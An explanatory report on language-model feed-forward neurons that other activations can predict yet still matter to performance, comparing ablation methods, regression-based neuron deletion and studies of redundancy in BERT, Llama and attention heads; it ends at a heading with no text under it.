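# Language-model neurons that are predictable from other activations yet contribute to performance

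## What it means for a neuron to be predictable, unexplained and useful

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Much of the computation takes place in neurons, simple units that each produce one number, called an activation, at every position in the text. Researchers who want to understand a model often study its neurons individually. They collect the texts on which a neuron is most active, compare its activations with those of other neurons, and switch it off to see what the model does worse.

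A neuron can be predictable, unexplained and useful at the same time. For example, a simple formula might recover the activation of a neuron in a middle layer almost exactly from the activations of other neurons in that layer. The texts that activate it most might include a recipe, a court ruling and some Python code, with no pattern that anyone can find. Removing the neuron might still make the model worse at predicting text, even though the neuron seems redundant and its activity looks like noise.

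A neuron that is predictable, unexplained and useful is a hypothetical case. Researchers have measured predictability, interpretability and usefulness separately, but no published study appears to have identified neurons that are both predictable and unexplained and then removed them. It therefore matters which property the experimenters tested in each study.

### The feed-forward layer

The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's embedding and everything that the attention heads and feed-forward layers have added so far. Attention heads move information between positions, while the feed-forward layer, or MLP, works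 on each position separately. The neurons in this report are the MLP's hidden units.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Like many recent models it uses a design named SwiGLU, which Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, set out step by step. The layer takes the residual stream vector, rescaled to a standard size, as its input h. Two matrices multiply h:

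g = W_gate h  and  z = W_up h

Both results have 14,336 entries, one for each neuron. Then comes the nonlinearity:

u = SiLU(g) ⊙ z,  where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative numbers and close to x for large positive ones, so g acts as a gate on z. The sign ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Entry uᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and it can be negative, because zᵢ can. A third matrix turns the activations back into 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream:

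y = W_down u

Column i of W_down is the neuron's write direction, vᵢ. It is the same for every text, so y is the sum u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … over all the neurons. Setting uᵢ to zero changes y by −uᵢvᵢ and leaves the other terms unchanged. Cherilyn and Safaai call the neurons channels, as pruning papers often do. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simpler design with no gate, only an input matrix, a nonlinearity and an output matrix. Zeroing a neuron means the same thing in that design.

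### Predictable, and from what

Researchers usually score a prediction by R², the share of the neuron's variance that the predictor explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the activation)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictor does no better than always guessing the neuron's mean. The test has to use text the predictor was not fitted on, because a formula with thousands of inputs can match its training data by chance.

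Calling a neuron predictable is meaningful only if we specify the inputs, the type of predictor and the test data. Every neuron is an exact function of h, its layer's input, so a predictor that is given h and may use the SwiGLU formula scores 1 on every neuron in the model. In principle, a predictor given the layer's other 14,335 activations should do almost as well, because they all depend on the same 4,096 numbers, which gives far more equations than unknowns. Li and Janson state, as background rather than as a measurement, that a neuron's value can typically be recovered almost deterministically from the other neurons in its layer. If they are right, predictability by an unlimited predictor does not distinguish any neurons from the rest. Neurons differ in how well a limited predictor, most often a linear one, can predict them.

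Predictability also depends on where in the computation one measures. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to map the responses of one trained network onto the same layer of another. The two networks' responses were close to linearly related before the activation function, but the linear map did only moderately well after it. That experiment compared separately trained networks, but the algebra of SwiGLU gives a reason to expect something similar within a single layer. The entries of g and z are linear in h, and since there are 14,336 of each and only 4,096 numbers in h, most of them are exact linear combinations of the others, a relation that breaks when SiLU(g) is multiplied by z.

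A layer's average R² can also overstate how predictable its individual neurons are. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) predicts all of a layer's activations from a subset of them and reports a mean R² weighted by each neuron's variance. This mean can be high even if the predictions for many low-variance neurons are poor, and it includes the neurons in the subset, which predict themselves.

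"Unexplained" has no measure as exact as R². The usual procedure is to take the texts that activate a neuron most, have a person or another language model describe them, and check whether the description predicts the neuron's activation on new text. A neuron counts as unexplained when no description passes this test. The label therefore depends on which descriptions were tried, and these mainly cover the neuron's inputs. Its write direction might be easy to describe even when the texts that activate it most seem unrelated.

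### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

A neuron is useful if the model does worse without it. The standard measure of performance is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. Cherilyn and Safaai report a perplexity of 6.2 for the intact Llama-3.1-8B, which is a loss of 1.82 nats, or about the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens.

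*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) removes sets of neurons that carry a particular construct and compares the rise in loss with the average rise from removing 20 random sets of the same size. For a construct labelled Try, the baseline loss was 0.088 nats (a typical probability of 92%), and removing its carriers raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than the random-set average. A rise of 5.95 nats divides the probability of the right token by about 380. The random sets are a necessary but imperfect control, because a few of them happened to include neurons on which the model relied heavily.

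Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed single feed-forward neurons from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The median effect was 0.000024 nats, smaller than the 0.0001 nats produced by a disturbance the size of a rounding error. A study that reports no effect from removing a neuron may therefore have been unable to measure the effect.

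KL divergence compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's instead of with the real text. If the intact model gives token t the probability p(t) and the ablated model gives it q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), again in nats. It is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports the mean divergence for every subset of a small group of neurons. Li and Janson prefer KL divergence to the loss because it needs far less data, since the intact model provides a whole distribution at each position instead of the single next token in the text.

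The divergence and the loss measure different things. Li and Janson give the example of a model that computes a nearly optimal prediction and then adds noise that neither helps nor hurts on average. Removing the source of the noise changes the predictions, so the divergence is positive, but the loss does not change. A neuron can therefore affect a model's behaviour without contributing to its performance, and only the loss (or accuracy on some task) can show whether it contributes.

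Averaging the loss over all tokens can also partly hide a neuron's effect. For one neuron in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), ablation tended to raise the loss on tokens that the model had predicted well and lower it on tokens that it had predicted badly. Loss and accuracy can also rank models differently. Mishra pruned attention heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by two different rankings, and the version that solved 20.5 percentage points fewer maths problems had a lower loss on reasoning text, by 0.35 nats. This result is tentative because there were only three runs and the interval around the accuracy gap includes zero.

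### Ways to remove a neuron

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the current text. A replacement is needed because the later layers require a number as input. Four choices are common.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How much does the model depend on the neuron's whole contribution, including any part that never varies? |
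| Mean | The neuron's average over a set of texts | How much does it depend on the neuron's departures from that average? |
| Resample | The neuron's value on another text | What happens when the neuron carries a real value that belongs to a different text? |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | How well could the rest of the model do with any fixed value in that place? |

Zero ablation changes the layer's output by −uᵢvᵢ, and mean ablation changes it by −(uᵢ − ūᵢ)vᵢ, where ūᵢ is the neuron's average activation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that the two can have very different effects. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 feed-forward neurons whose zeroing hurt most. The outcome measure was the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong options.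 Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the same 12 cut it by 24% on ten new questions. When Yavuz instead set the neurons to their mean values, or to their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed.

The activations were almost constant, with a median size of 2.53 and a median deviation from the mean of 0.12. The model relied on a fixed contribution from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information specific to the question. R² understates how predictable such neurons are. Predicting the mean every time is typically off by only about five percent, but it scores an R² of 0 because R² counts only the variance around the mean.

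Zero is not a special "off" value for a neuron, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. When *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tried to suppress neurons associated with particular languages, setting them to zero did not produce the intended effect, so it had to use −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. Choosing a value for its effect is reasonable when steering a model, but it would be circular when measuring a neuron's importance.

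Li and Janson split the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the text as a different text, or may conflict with the remaining components in a way that never occurred in training. Suppose a model has to tell two equally likely inputs apart and relies on one component to do it. Without that component's information, it can do no better than give each input a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If an experimenter inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

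Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as small as a fixed value can. No random replacement can do better, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average is never lower than its lowest member. Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so these percentages do not carry over to single neurons. Spoofing does occur with single neurons, and it should be worst for predictable ones, because their old values can still be predicted from their neighbours and almost any constant contradicts that prediction. Replacing the neuron's value with the predicted one avoids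 the contradiction, but it removes only the unpredicted part.

The choice of replacement value matters more for some components than for others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy under zero and mean ablation. The drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in five model families, where mean activations were so close to zero that the two interventions are nearly the same. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often far from zero. (The paper speaks of "units", which may not be feed-forward neurons in the sense used here.) *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language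 Models* (2026) repeated its main comparison in a 32-billion-parameter model with zeros, means and values from altered inputs. Each time, removing the neurons tied to a domain hurt performance in that domain more than in others.

The ablation methods also have no fixed order of severity. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) ablated a random half of the "neurons" in Mistral 7B, meaning coordinates inside attention heads. The loss rose from 1.89 nats to 2.43 with mean ablation, 2.49 with zeroing and between 4.52 and 5.88 with resampling. Resampling was harmless in Yavuz's capital questions, probably because Yavuz took the replacement values from near-identical questions, while Pochinkov and colleagues took them from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*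 (2026) found mean ablation of neurons less stable than zeroing in reward models, which score the answers of other models. A claim that a neuron matters is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement value and the texts that supplied it.

### Informational and functional redundancy

Predictable but useful neurons are puzzling largely because people confuse two kinds of redundancy. A neuron is informationally redundant if it adds almost no information beyond what other activations carry, and functionally redundant if removing it barely changes the model's performance.

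*Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) studies layers and tokens in models that process images and text. It calls a representation informationally redundant when its conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about it once another representation is known, is close to zero. It calls the representation functionally redundant when the best possible estimate of the target from one of the two is close to the best possible estimate from the other. Under some technical assumptions, the paper proves that informational redundancy implies functional redundancy. This seems to imply that a neuron that is predictable from other activations adds little to performance.

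The proof concerns the best possible estimates, so it in effect allows the model to relearn how to use whatever information is left, whereas ablation leaves the later layers' weights unchanged. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation a, with write directions v₁ and v₂. Together they add a(v₁ + v₂) to the residual stream. Without the second neuron, the first adds only av₁. No information about a is lost, so an optimal estimator could still compute from av₁ whatever it computed before. But the actual later layers were trained to work with a(v₁ + v₂), so the output gets worse unless they are insensitive to v₂ or compensate for the change (self-repair).

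An unpredictable neuron isn't necessarily useful either. It can carry information that no other activation holds, but if no later layer responds to its write direction, removing it doesn't affect the model's performance.

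## Why a predictable neuron can still be needed

Two neurons with identical activations are an extreme case. Real neurons are at best nearly predictable, and usually only from many others together. For these neurons too, we can use simple algebra to calculate exactly how much each kind of ablation removes from the layer's output, and what change to the remaining weights would compensate for most of that removal.

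### What each ablation takes away

At any one token, a feed-forward layer with n neurons outputs

y = b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

where b is a bias, a fixed vector that some models add at every token. Llama-3.1-8B has none in these layers, so its b is zero.

Now take one neuron, k, and fit a linear regression that predicts its activation from the other neurons in the layer at the same token:

uₖ = c + Σ βᵢuᵢ + ε

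The sum runs over every neuron except k. The intercept c and the coefficients βᵢ are fixed numbers, and ε is the error at each token. Least-squares fitting gives ε a mean of zero and no correlation with the other activations, at least on the text used for the fit. The variance of uₖ then splits into a predicted share, R², and a share from ε, 1 − R².

Predicted-value replacement sets the neuron's activation to c + Σ βᵢuᵢ, computed separately at each token, so the output loses only εvₖ. Zero ablation, mean ablation and predicted-value replacement all move the output along the line of vₖ and differ only in how far they move it. The table gives the average squared size of the change, where ūₖ is the neuron's mean, σ² its variance and ‖vₖ‖² the squared length of its write direction. The last column gives the result for a neuron with mean 1, variance 4, a write direction of length 1 and an R² of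 0.95.

| Intervention | Change in output | Mean squared size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −uₖvₖ | (ūₖ² + σ²)‖vₖ‖² | 5 |
| Mean ablation | −(uₖ − ūₖ)vₖ | σ²‖vₖ‖² | 4 |
| Predicted-value replacement | −εvₖ | (1 − R²)σ²‖vₖ‖² | 0.2 |

Zeroing this neuron disturbs the layer 25 times as much as replacing it with its predicted value. The R² of 0.95 measures how closely the predicted values match the real ones, so it doesn't imply that zero ablation is almost harmless.

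The first two rows differ only by ūₖ²‖vₖ‖², which vanishes when the mean is zero. The mean is a prediction that uses no inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a slightly better prediction, a separate mean for each position in the text, so the ablation preserves any part of the activation that depends only on position. Regression on the other neurons preserves much more of the activation.

### Deleting the neuron and adjusting the others

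Putting the regression into the formula for the output gives

y = (b + cvₖ) + Σ uᵢ(vᵢ + βᵢvₖ) + εvₖ

where the sum again leaves out neuron k. The neuron's activation no longer appears, except through ε. An engineer can therefore add βᵢvₖ to the write direction of every other neuron, add cvₖ to the bias and delete neuron k. The new output differs from the old one by −εvₖ at every token, exactly as with predicted-value replacement. This takes no further training, and nothing outside the layer changes.

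Zhang and Yang (2026), in *CORP*, derive the same adjustment for pruning a whole set of neurons from a model. They show that its advantage over plain deletion comes partly from restoring the mean and partly from restoring the predictable variance. In the example, restoring the mean removes 1 of the original 5 and restoring the predictable variance removes 3.8, which leaves 0.2. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) restores only the mean, by moving it into the bias, which amounts to a permanent mean ablation. *FASP* (2025) applies a similar least-squares adjustment to language models.

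A high R² therefore means that the model could do without neuron k if each other neuron i wrote along vᵢ + βᵢvₖ instead of vᵢ. The other neurons contain nearly all the information in uₖ, but without this change, removing neuron k also removes the predictable part of its output, which later layers may depend on.

The adjustment works only with a linear predictor whose inputs come from the same layer and the same token, because W_down can only multiply those activations by fixed weights. A nonlinear predictor, or one that uses another layer's activations, can supply a replacement value but can't be folded into the write directions. *Wiring Beats Blending* (Yenugula, 2026) gives a more general rule that the adjustment is well defined only where no normalisation (rescaling to a standard size) comes between the deleted values and the matrix that reads them. W_down meets this condition even in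 a SwiGLU layer, since the gating happens earlier. Matrices that read the residual stream don't meet it, because deleting some of the stream's entries changes how normalisation scales the rest.

Several neurons may each be safe to delete alone but not together. Two identical neurons predict each other perfectly, so each has an R² of 1, but deleting both loses everything they carried. The loss from deleting a group depends on how well the remaining neurons predict the deleted ones, and a neuron's R² can be much lower when it is predicted from only the remaining neurons than from all the others. Zhang and Yang removed half the feed-forward neurons (and half of some attention dimensions) from DeiT-Large, an image classifier. On new images, an adjustment to compensate for the deletion recovered 47% of what the deleted feed-forward neurons had contributed, measured by squared size.

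The coefficients also depend on the text used to fit them. Zhang and Yang show that the error on new data is at most the sum of three terms: twice the smallest error any linear prediction could achieve on that data, a term that grows with the number of kept neurons divided by the number of samples, and a term for the difference between the old and new correlations. In a Llama-sized layer, the regression has 14,335 coefficients for each deleted neuron, so the fit needs many times that number of tokens.

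### When a small unexplained part matters

R² is an average over tokens, so it can hide rare but large errors. Suppose the example neuron's ε is zero on 99% of tokens. Its mean square over all tokens is 0.2, so its mean square on the remaining 1% must be 20. The typical error on those tokens is about 4.5, more than twice the neuron's standard deviation of 2, even though R² is 0.95.

If predicted-value replacement raised the loss by 2 nats on 1% of tokens and had no effect elsewhere, the average loss would rise by 0.02 nats and perplexity by about 2%, which is easy to overlook. But where the loss rose, the model would give the correct token only about a seventh of its previous probability. If the affected tokens all came from one programming language, the neuron would matter a great deal to anyone using the model for that language.

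This also suggests where to look for the role of a neuron that seems to have none. The texts with the highest activations mostly reflect the predictable part, because that part is larger. The texts where ε is largest in magnitude show what the neuron adds to the other neurons, and they could have a pattern even when the texts with the highest activations do not.

A small ε can matter on every token too, if the neuron cancels something. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 write in opposite directions, v and −v, with activations

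u₁ = a + s  and  u₂ = a

where a and s are uncorrelated and have mean zero, a has variance 100 and s has variance 1. Together the neurons write sv, because a cancels. Neuron 1 predicts neuron 2 with an R² of 100/101, or 0.99. The best prediction of u₂ is 100/101 of u₁, and with that value in place of u₂ the pair writes (a + s)v/101. The signal s has shrunk by a factor of 101, and what is left of it is mixed with ten times as much a. An R² of 0.99 has not saved it.

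Neuron 2 carries no information about s, and we can't learn anything about what the pair writes from the texts that activate it most, but the layer still needs it. R² compares ε with the neuron's own variance, while the later layers receive only the total that the neurons write along v. Here ε has a variance of 0.99 and the whole signal has a variance of 1. The pair is an invented example, and experiments are needed to find out how often trained models contain anything like it. But it shows that no R² below 1 guarantees that the adjusted model will work.

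The squared sizes in the table measure damage to the layer's output. Even large damage there may have little effect on the model's predictions if the later layers are insensitive to vₖ.

### What the number of dimensions implies

The layer has far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, but this does not necessarily make most neurons superfluous. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 14,336 entries of g are linear in the 4,096 entries of h, so they satisfy at least 14,336 − 4,096 = 10,240 independent linear equations at every token. The same is true of the entries of z.

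These equations generally no longer hold after the nonlinearity is applied. For example, suppose two neurons without gates have inputs x and 2x to SiLU. At x = 1 their activations are 0.73 and 1.76, a ratio of 2.4, and at x = −1 they are −0.27 and −0.24, a ratio of 0.9, so no fixed coefficient converts one activation into the other. Yenugula makes the same point about GELU, a similar function, because applying it to a mixture of numbers gives a different result from mixing the outputs.

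Some activations can still be linearly related. SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) equals x exactly, so inputs of x, −x, 2x and −2x give activations u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄ that satisfy u₃ − u₄ = 2(u₁ − u₂). But there is no obvious reason for training to produce such sets, and the number of dimensions in h doesn't force any linear relation among the activations of a SwiGLU layer. When g is small, SiLU(g) is close to g/2, so each activation is roughly a weighted sum of products of two entries of h. With 4,096 entries there are about 8.4 million different products, more than enough for 14,336 activations to be linearly independent.

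Any near-dependence among the activations must therefore come from the particular weights or from the texts, which may use only a small part of the range that h could cover. Zhang and Yang found that the activations in DeiT-Base, another image classifier, were strongly concentrated in a few directions. Its feed-forward layers have 3,072 neurons each, but their effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the activations use, was between 136 and 354. This is little evidence about individual neurons in a language model, whose predictability has to be measured by fitting the regression.

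Llama's W_down turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 numbers, so the activations can vary in at least 10,240 dimensions without changing the layer's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that the output matrices it examined had full rank, with almost all singular values well above zero. If Llama's W_down also has full rank, the number is exactly 10,240.

These patterns involve several neurons at once. If v₃ equals v₁ + v₂, raising u₃ by 1 and lowering u₁ and u₂ by 1 leaves the output the same, but changing u₃ alone changes it. Similarly, in the cancelling pair above, *a* raises and lowers both neurons together, so its effects on the layer's output cancel until an ablation removes one of the neurons.

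*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) gives the general algebra, splitting a direction in activation space into a part that W_down maps to zero and a part that affects the output. When an experimenter swaps the activations of two texts along the whole direction, a difference that lay entirely in the first part can reach the output through the second. Changing a single neuron normally involves both parts. In a full-rank layer of Llama's size, on average only 4,096/14,336, or 29%, of the squared length of a one-neuron change lies in the part that affects the output. An ablation can therefore do damage by exposing variation that the intact layer would have cancelled. Such damage is real but is weak evidence of what the neuron represents.

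Both counts describe the layer as a whole, so neither can show which neurons the model could lose.

### Degeneracy and the Local Interaction Basis

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, hoped to use linear dependence to make networks easier to understand. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a network's parameters degenerate when many different settings of them produce the same behaviour. Linearly dependent activations are one of the three causes they identify. (The others are linearly dependent gradients and ReLU neurons, a simpler type, that switch on for the same inputs.)

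Suppose the activations in a layer satisfy c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … = 0 on all the training data. Then adding any multiple of these coefficients to the weights that compute one output doesn't change that output on the training data. If the layer has 4,096 outputs, each such equation gives 4,096 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the outputs on that data. Bushnaq and colleagues use this freedom to fold a dependent neuron's weights into those of the other neurons and disconnect it, which is the adjustment above with ε equal to zero.

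If u₃ = u₁ + u₂, any two of the three neurons can replace the third, so no single neuron is the redundant one. An engineer can delete neuron 3 after adding v₃ to both v₁ and v₂, or delete neuron 1 after adding v₁ to v₃ and subtracting v₁ from v₂.

Bushnaq and colleagues derive most of these results only for fully connected networks, though they expect them to extend to transformers. They note that the dependence is never exact in practice, so someone has to decide how small an error to ignore. They also note that a relation that holds on the training data may fail on other text. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, gives some protection against this because it shrinks whatever part of the weights has no effect on the training data. For two identical neurons, weight decay makes v₁ and v₂ equal, so the trained model can end up relying on both.

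In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) turned the theory into a method that replaces the original coordinates at each chosen point in a network with new directions. The method first finds the principal components of the activations (uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance) and drops those with almost no variance. It then measures how strongly each remaining direction affects the next chosen layer, drops those with almost no effect, and rotates the rest so that each should interact with few directions in that layer. If dependence was the reason networks were hard to interpret, the new directions should have been easier to interpret.

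The new method worked to some extent on small networks. In transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, principal components alone left about 14 irrelevant directions in the middle layer across five training runs, while the new method left 3. In a small image classifier, the method found one direction that separated animals from vehicles. Correcting its value to match the true category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the classifier used this direction to tell animals from vehicles.

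The method failed on language models, and Apollo Research summed up the work as "mostly a negative result". In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random selection of the others had no clear meaning. The new directions were about as interpretable as principal components. Using either set of directions, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions between layers before the loss rose by 0.1 nats. The new directions did slightly better, but the results were noisy.

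The researchers suspect they were wrong to assume that a model has no more features than dimensions. If it represents many more features than it has dimensions, each active only rarely, no rotation of the coordinates can give every feature its own axis. In the language models, the method changed the coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers, so the experiment did not directly test feed-forward neurons. It is still evidence that removing dependence is not enough to make what remains interpretable. This does not affect the algebra of deleting neurons, which holds whether or not the neurons are interpretable.

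### An experiment to separate the cases

In theory, removing a predictable neuron might hurt performance because the model depends on a constant that the neuron supplies, on its predictable variation, or on the small part that the other neurons can't predict. Comparing zero ablation, mean ablation, predicted-value replacement, and deletion with adjusted weights on the same neurons would distinguish these explanations.

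| Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Predicted value or adjusted deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | The model needs a constant from the neuron |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | The model needs the predictable variation, which the other neurons can supply after adjustment |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | The model needs the part that the predictor misses |
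| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | The model can do without the neuron, or later layers compensate |

Zeroing Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital cities hurts performance, but setting them to their means does not, so as a group they belong in the first row. The second row is the case where it seems paradoxical that a predictable neuron is still needed.

With a linear predictor from the same layer, predicted-value replacement and adjusted deletion must give the same loss up to rounding error. Running both is still useful because a disagreement would reveal a mistake in the code, and because adjusted deletion answers the objection that replacement just puts the neuron back by hand. With a nonlinear predictor, the two can differ. If replacement is harmless but adjusted deletion is harmful, the other neurons hold the information in a form that W_down cannot use. However, the predictor must not be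 powerful enough to reconstruct h, because replacement would then look harmless whatever the neuron did.

The regression should be fitted on different texts from those used to measure the loss, and the loss on the tokens with the largest ε should be reported separately. Both should exclude the first token of each text. Models often treat that token unusually, and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* exempts it from ablation for that reason. A few extreme activations there could dominate the variance and make R² meaningless for the rest of the text. Numerical precision also matters, because the median neuron in Mishra's study had an effect smaller than a rounding error. The test can separate the explanations only for neurons whose zero ablation does measurable harm, so an experimenter should find those first and then sort them by R².

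## How well other activations predict a neuron

The experiment above requires an R² for each neuron, and no published study appears to report one for the feed-forward neurons of a large language model. However, *Exploiting Non-Linear Redundancy for Neural Model Compression* (2020) predicts each activation in a layer as a linear combination of the layer's other activations, which is the same regression without an intercept. It presents this as a general method for shrinking networks of dense and convolutional layers.

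Two studies of language models come fairly close to measuring how well other activations predict a neuron. *Olica* (2025) prunes feed-forward neurons and then fits a ridge regression from the layer's input to the output that the layer has lost. The regression predicts the deleted neurons' combined output, so it could fit well even if some individual neurons are hard to predict. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains a linear regression to predict a single neuron's activation from the last layer's residual stream. But the neuron writes to that stream, so the inputs may include its own output. The study also defines the activation as SiLU(gᵢ), without the factor zᵢ.

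The rest of the evidence concerns other parts of the model, or other properties of its neurons.

### Correlated coordinates in BERT and XLNet

The often-repeated claim that 85% of a language model's neurons are redundant comes from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020), which studied BERT and XLNet, two early transformers. The paper uses "neuron" for a coordinate of the vector that passes from layer to layer, so its count excludes the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. BERT-base has 13 such vectors for each token, one from the embedding and one from each of its 12 layers. Each vector has 768 coordinates, which makes 9,984 "neurons" in total.

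The researchers computed the correlation r between every pair of coordinates over a set of texts (about 44,000 tokens for the general analysis). They defined the distance between two coordinates as 1 − |r| and merged coordinates into clusters while the average distance stayed under a threshold. They then kept one random coordinate from each cluster and trained a new classifier on the kept coordinates for each of eleven tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging or sentiment classification. The table gives the results for BERT, averaged over the tasks. With a single predictor, R² equals r².

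| Distance threshold | Lowest average correlation for a merge | R² at that correlation | Coordinates kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | – | 9,984 | 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8,072 | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 4,935 | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2,800 | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 659 | 72.5% |

The 85% figure comes from using the threshold of 0.7, at which two coordinates can count as redundant even if one explains only 9% of the other's variance. If we require correlations of about 0.9, only 19% of the coordinates drop out. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) repeats the 85% figure without mentioning the threshold.

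Accuracy probably held up at 0.7 because the tasks need so few coordinates. Dalvi and colleagues also chose coordinates for one task at a time. In BERT fine-tuned to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, ten coordinates gave 90.8% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for all 9,984. No task needed more than 750 coordinates to keep about 97% of the full performance. A second well-known figure, that at least 92% of neurons can be removed for a given task, comes from these results and includes coordinates that are irrelevant to the task rather than redundant. The paper also gives 92% for clustering in XLNet, but that number seems to average the kept coordinates over only four of the eleven tasks. The paper's table gives 85% over all eleven, the same as for BERT.

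The researchers removed these coordinates only from the input of the classifier, which then learned new weights for what was left. BERT still computed every coordinate, so neither figure means that BERT itself could do without them. The researchers tested only for informational redundancy with respect to these tasks, not for functional redundancy.

The architecture also creates some of the correlation. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a coordinate starts out as a copy of the same coordinate one layer earlier. At a threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained only coordinates from one layer or from adjacent layers. Feed-forward neurons are not copied from layer to layer, so they lack this source of correlation.

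### Predicting attention heads from other heads

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regression to recent models. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the head passes to the first.

The researchers recorded these vectors in Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B on about 30,000 tokens of web text. They used ordinary least squares to predict each head's vector from that of one other head in the same layer or an earlier one. They then fitted the best few predictors for each head together. For the keys in Llama, three heads gave a mean R² of 0.71 and five gave 0.76. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, R² was often above 0.85. The scores for a single predictor are less certain, because the paper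 gives the median as 0.57 in one place and about 0.50 in another.

Training produces this predictability. With random weights, Llama's average R² for one head predicting another was below 0.05, about what we should expect, since a head's 128 numbers cover only 3% of the layer's 4,096 input dimensions. In OLMo-2, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training, a head's best predictor was at first almost always in another layer. After 50,000 to 100,000 training steps, it was usually in the same layer. Over the same period, the key matrices of heads in one layer increasingly read the same directions in the input. Query matrices did so more slowly, and value matrices hardly at all.

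To save memory, the researchers then ran the models with predicted vectors in place of real ones, which is predicted-value replacement on a large scale. They reconstructed the keys and values of half the heads, chosen for their strong predictors, and stored those of the other half. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 63.6% to 58.1% in Qwen3-32B, from 58.5% to 54.0% in Falcon3-10B and from 55.7% to 45.8% in Llama. On six maths tasks, Llama lost 2.0 points when only keys were reconstructed, 4.3 with only values and 6.7 with both. Performance can therefore drop substantially even when R² looks high, at least when the errors of many heads add up.

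The fitted relations also depended on the text used to fit them. Llama normally scored 58.4% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. When half the heads were reconstructed, it scored 39.6% with regressions fitted on programming problems, 20.1% with regressions fitted on maths problems and 12.8% with regressions fitted on psychology questions.

The 0.76 for attention heads may not apply to neurons. A head's keys and values are linear functions of the layer's input, so if two heads' matrices use the same directions of that input, each head's keys and values can be predicted from the other's. This does not follow for two neurons, because their activations are nonlinear functions of the input.

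### Matching neurons across training runs

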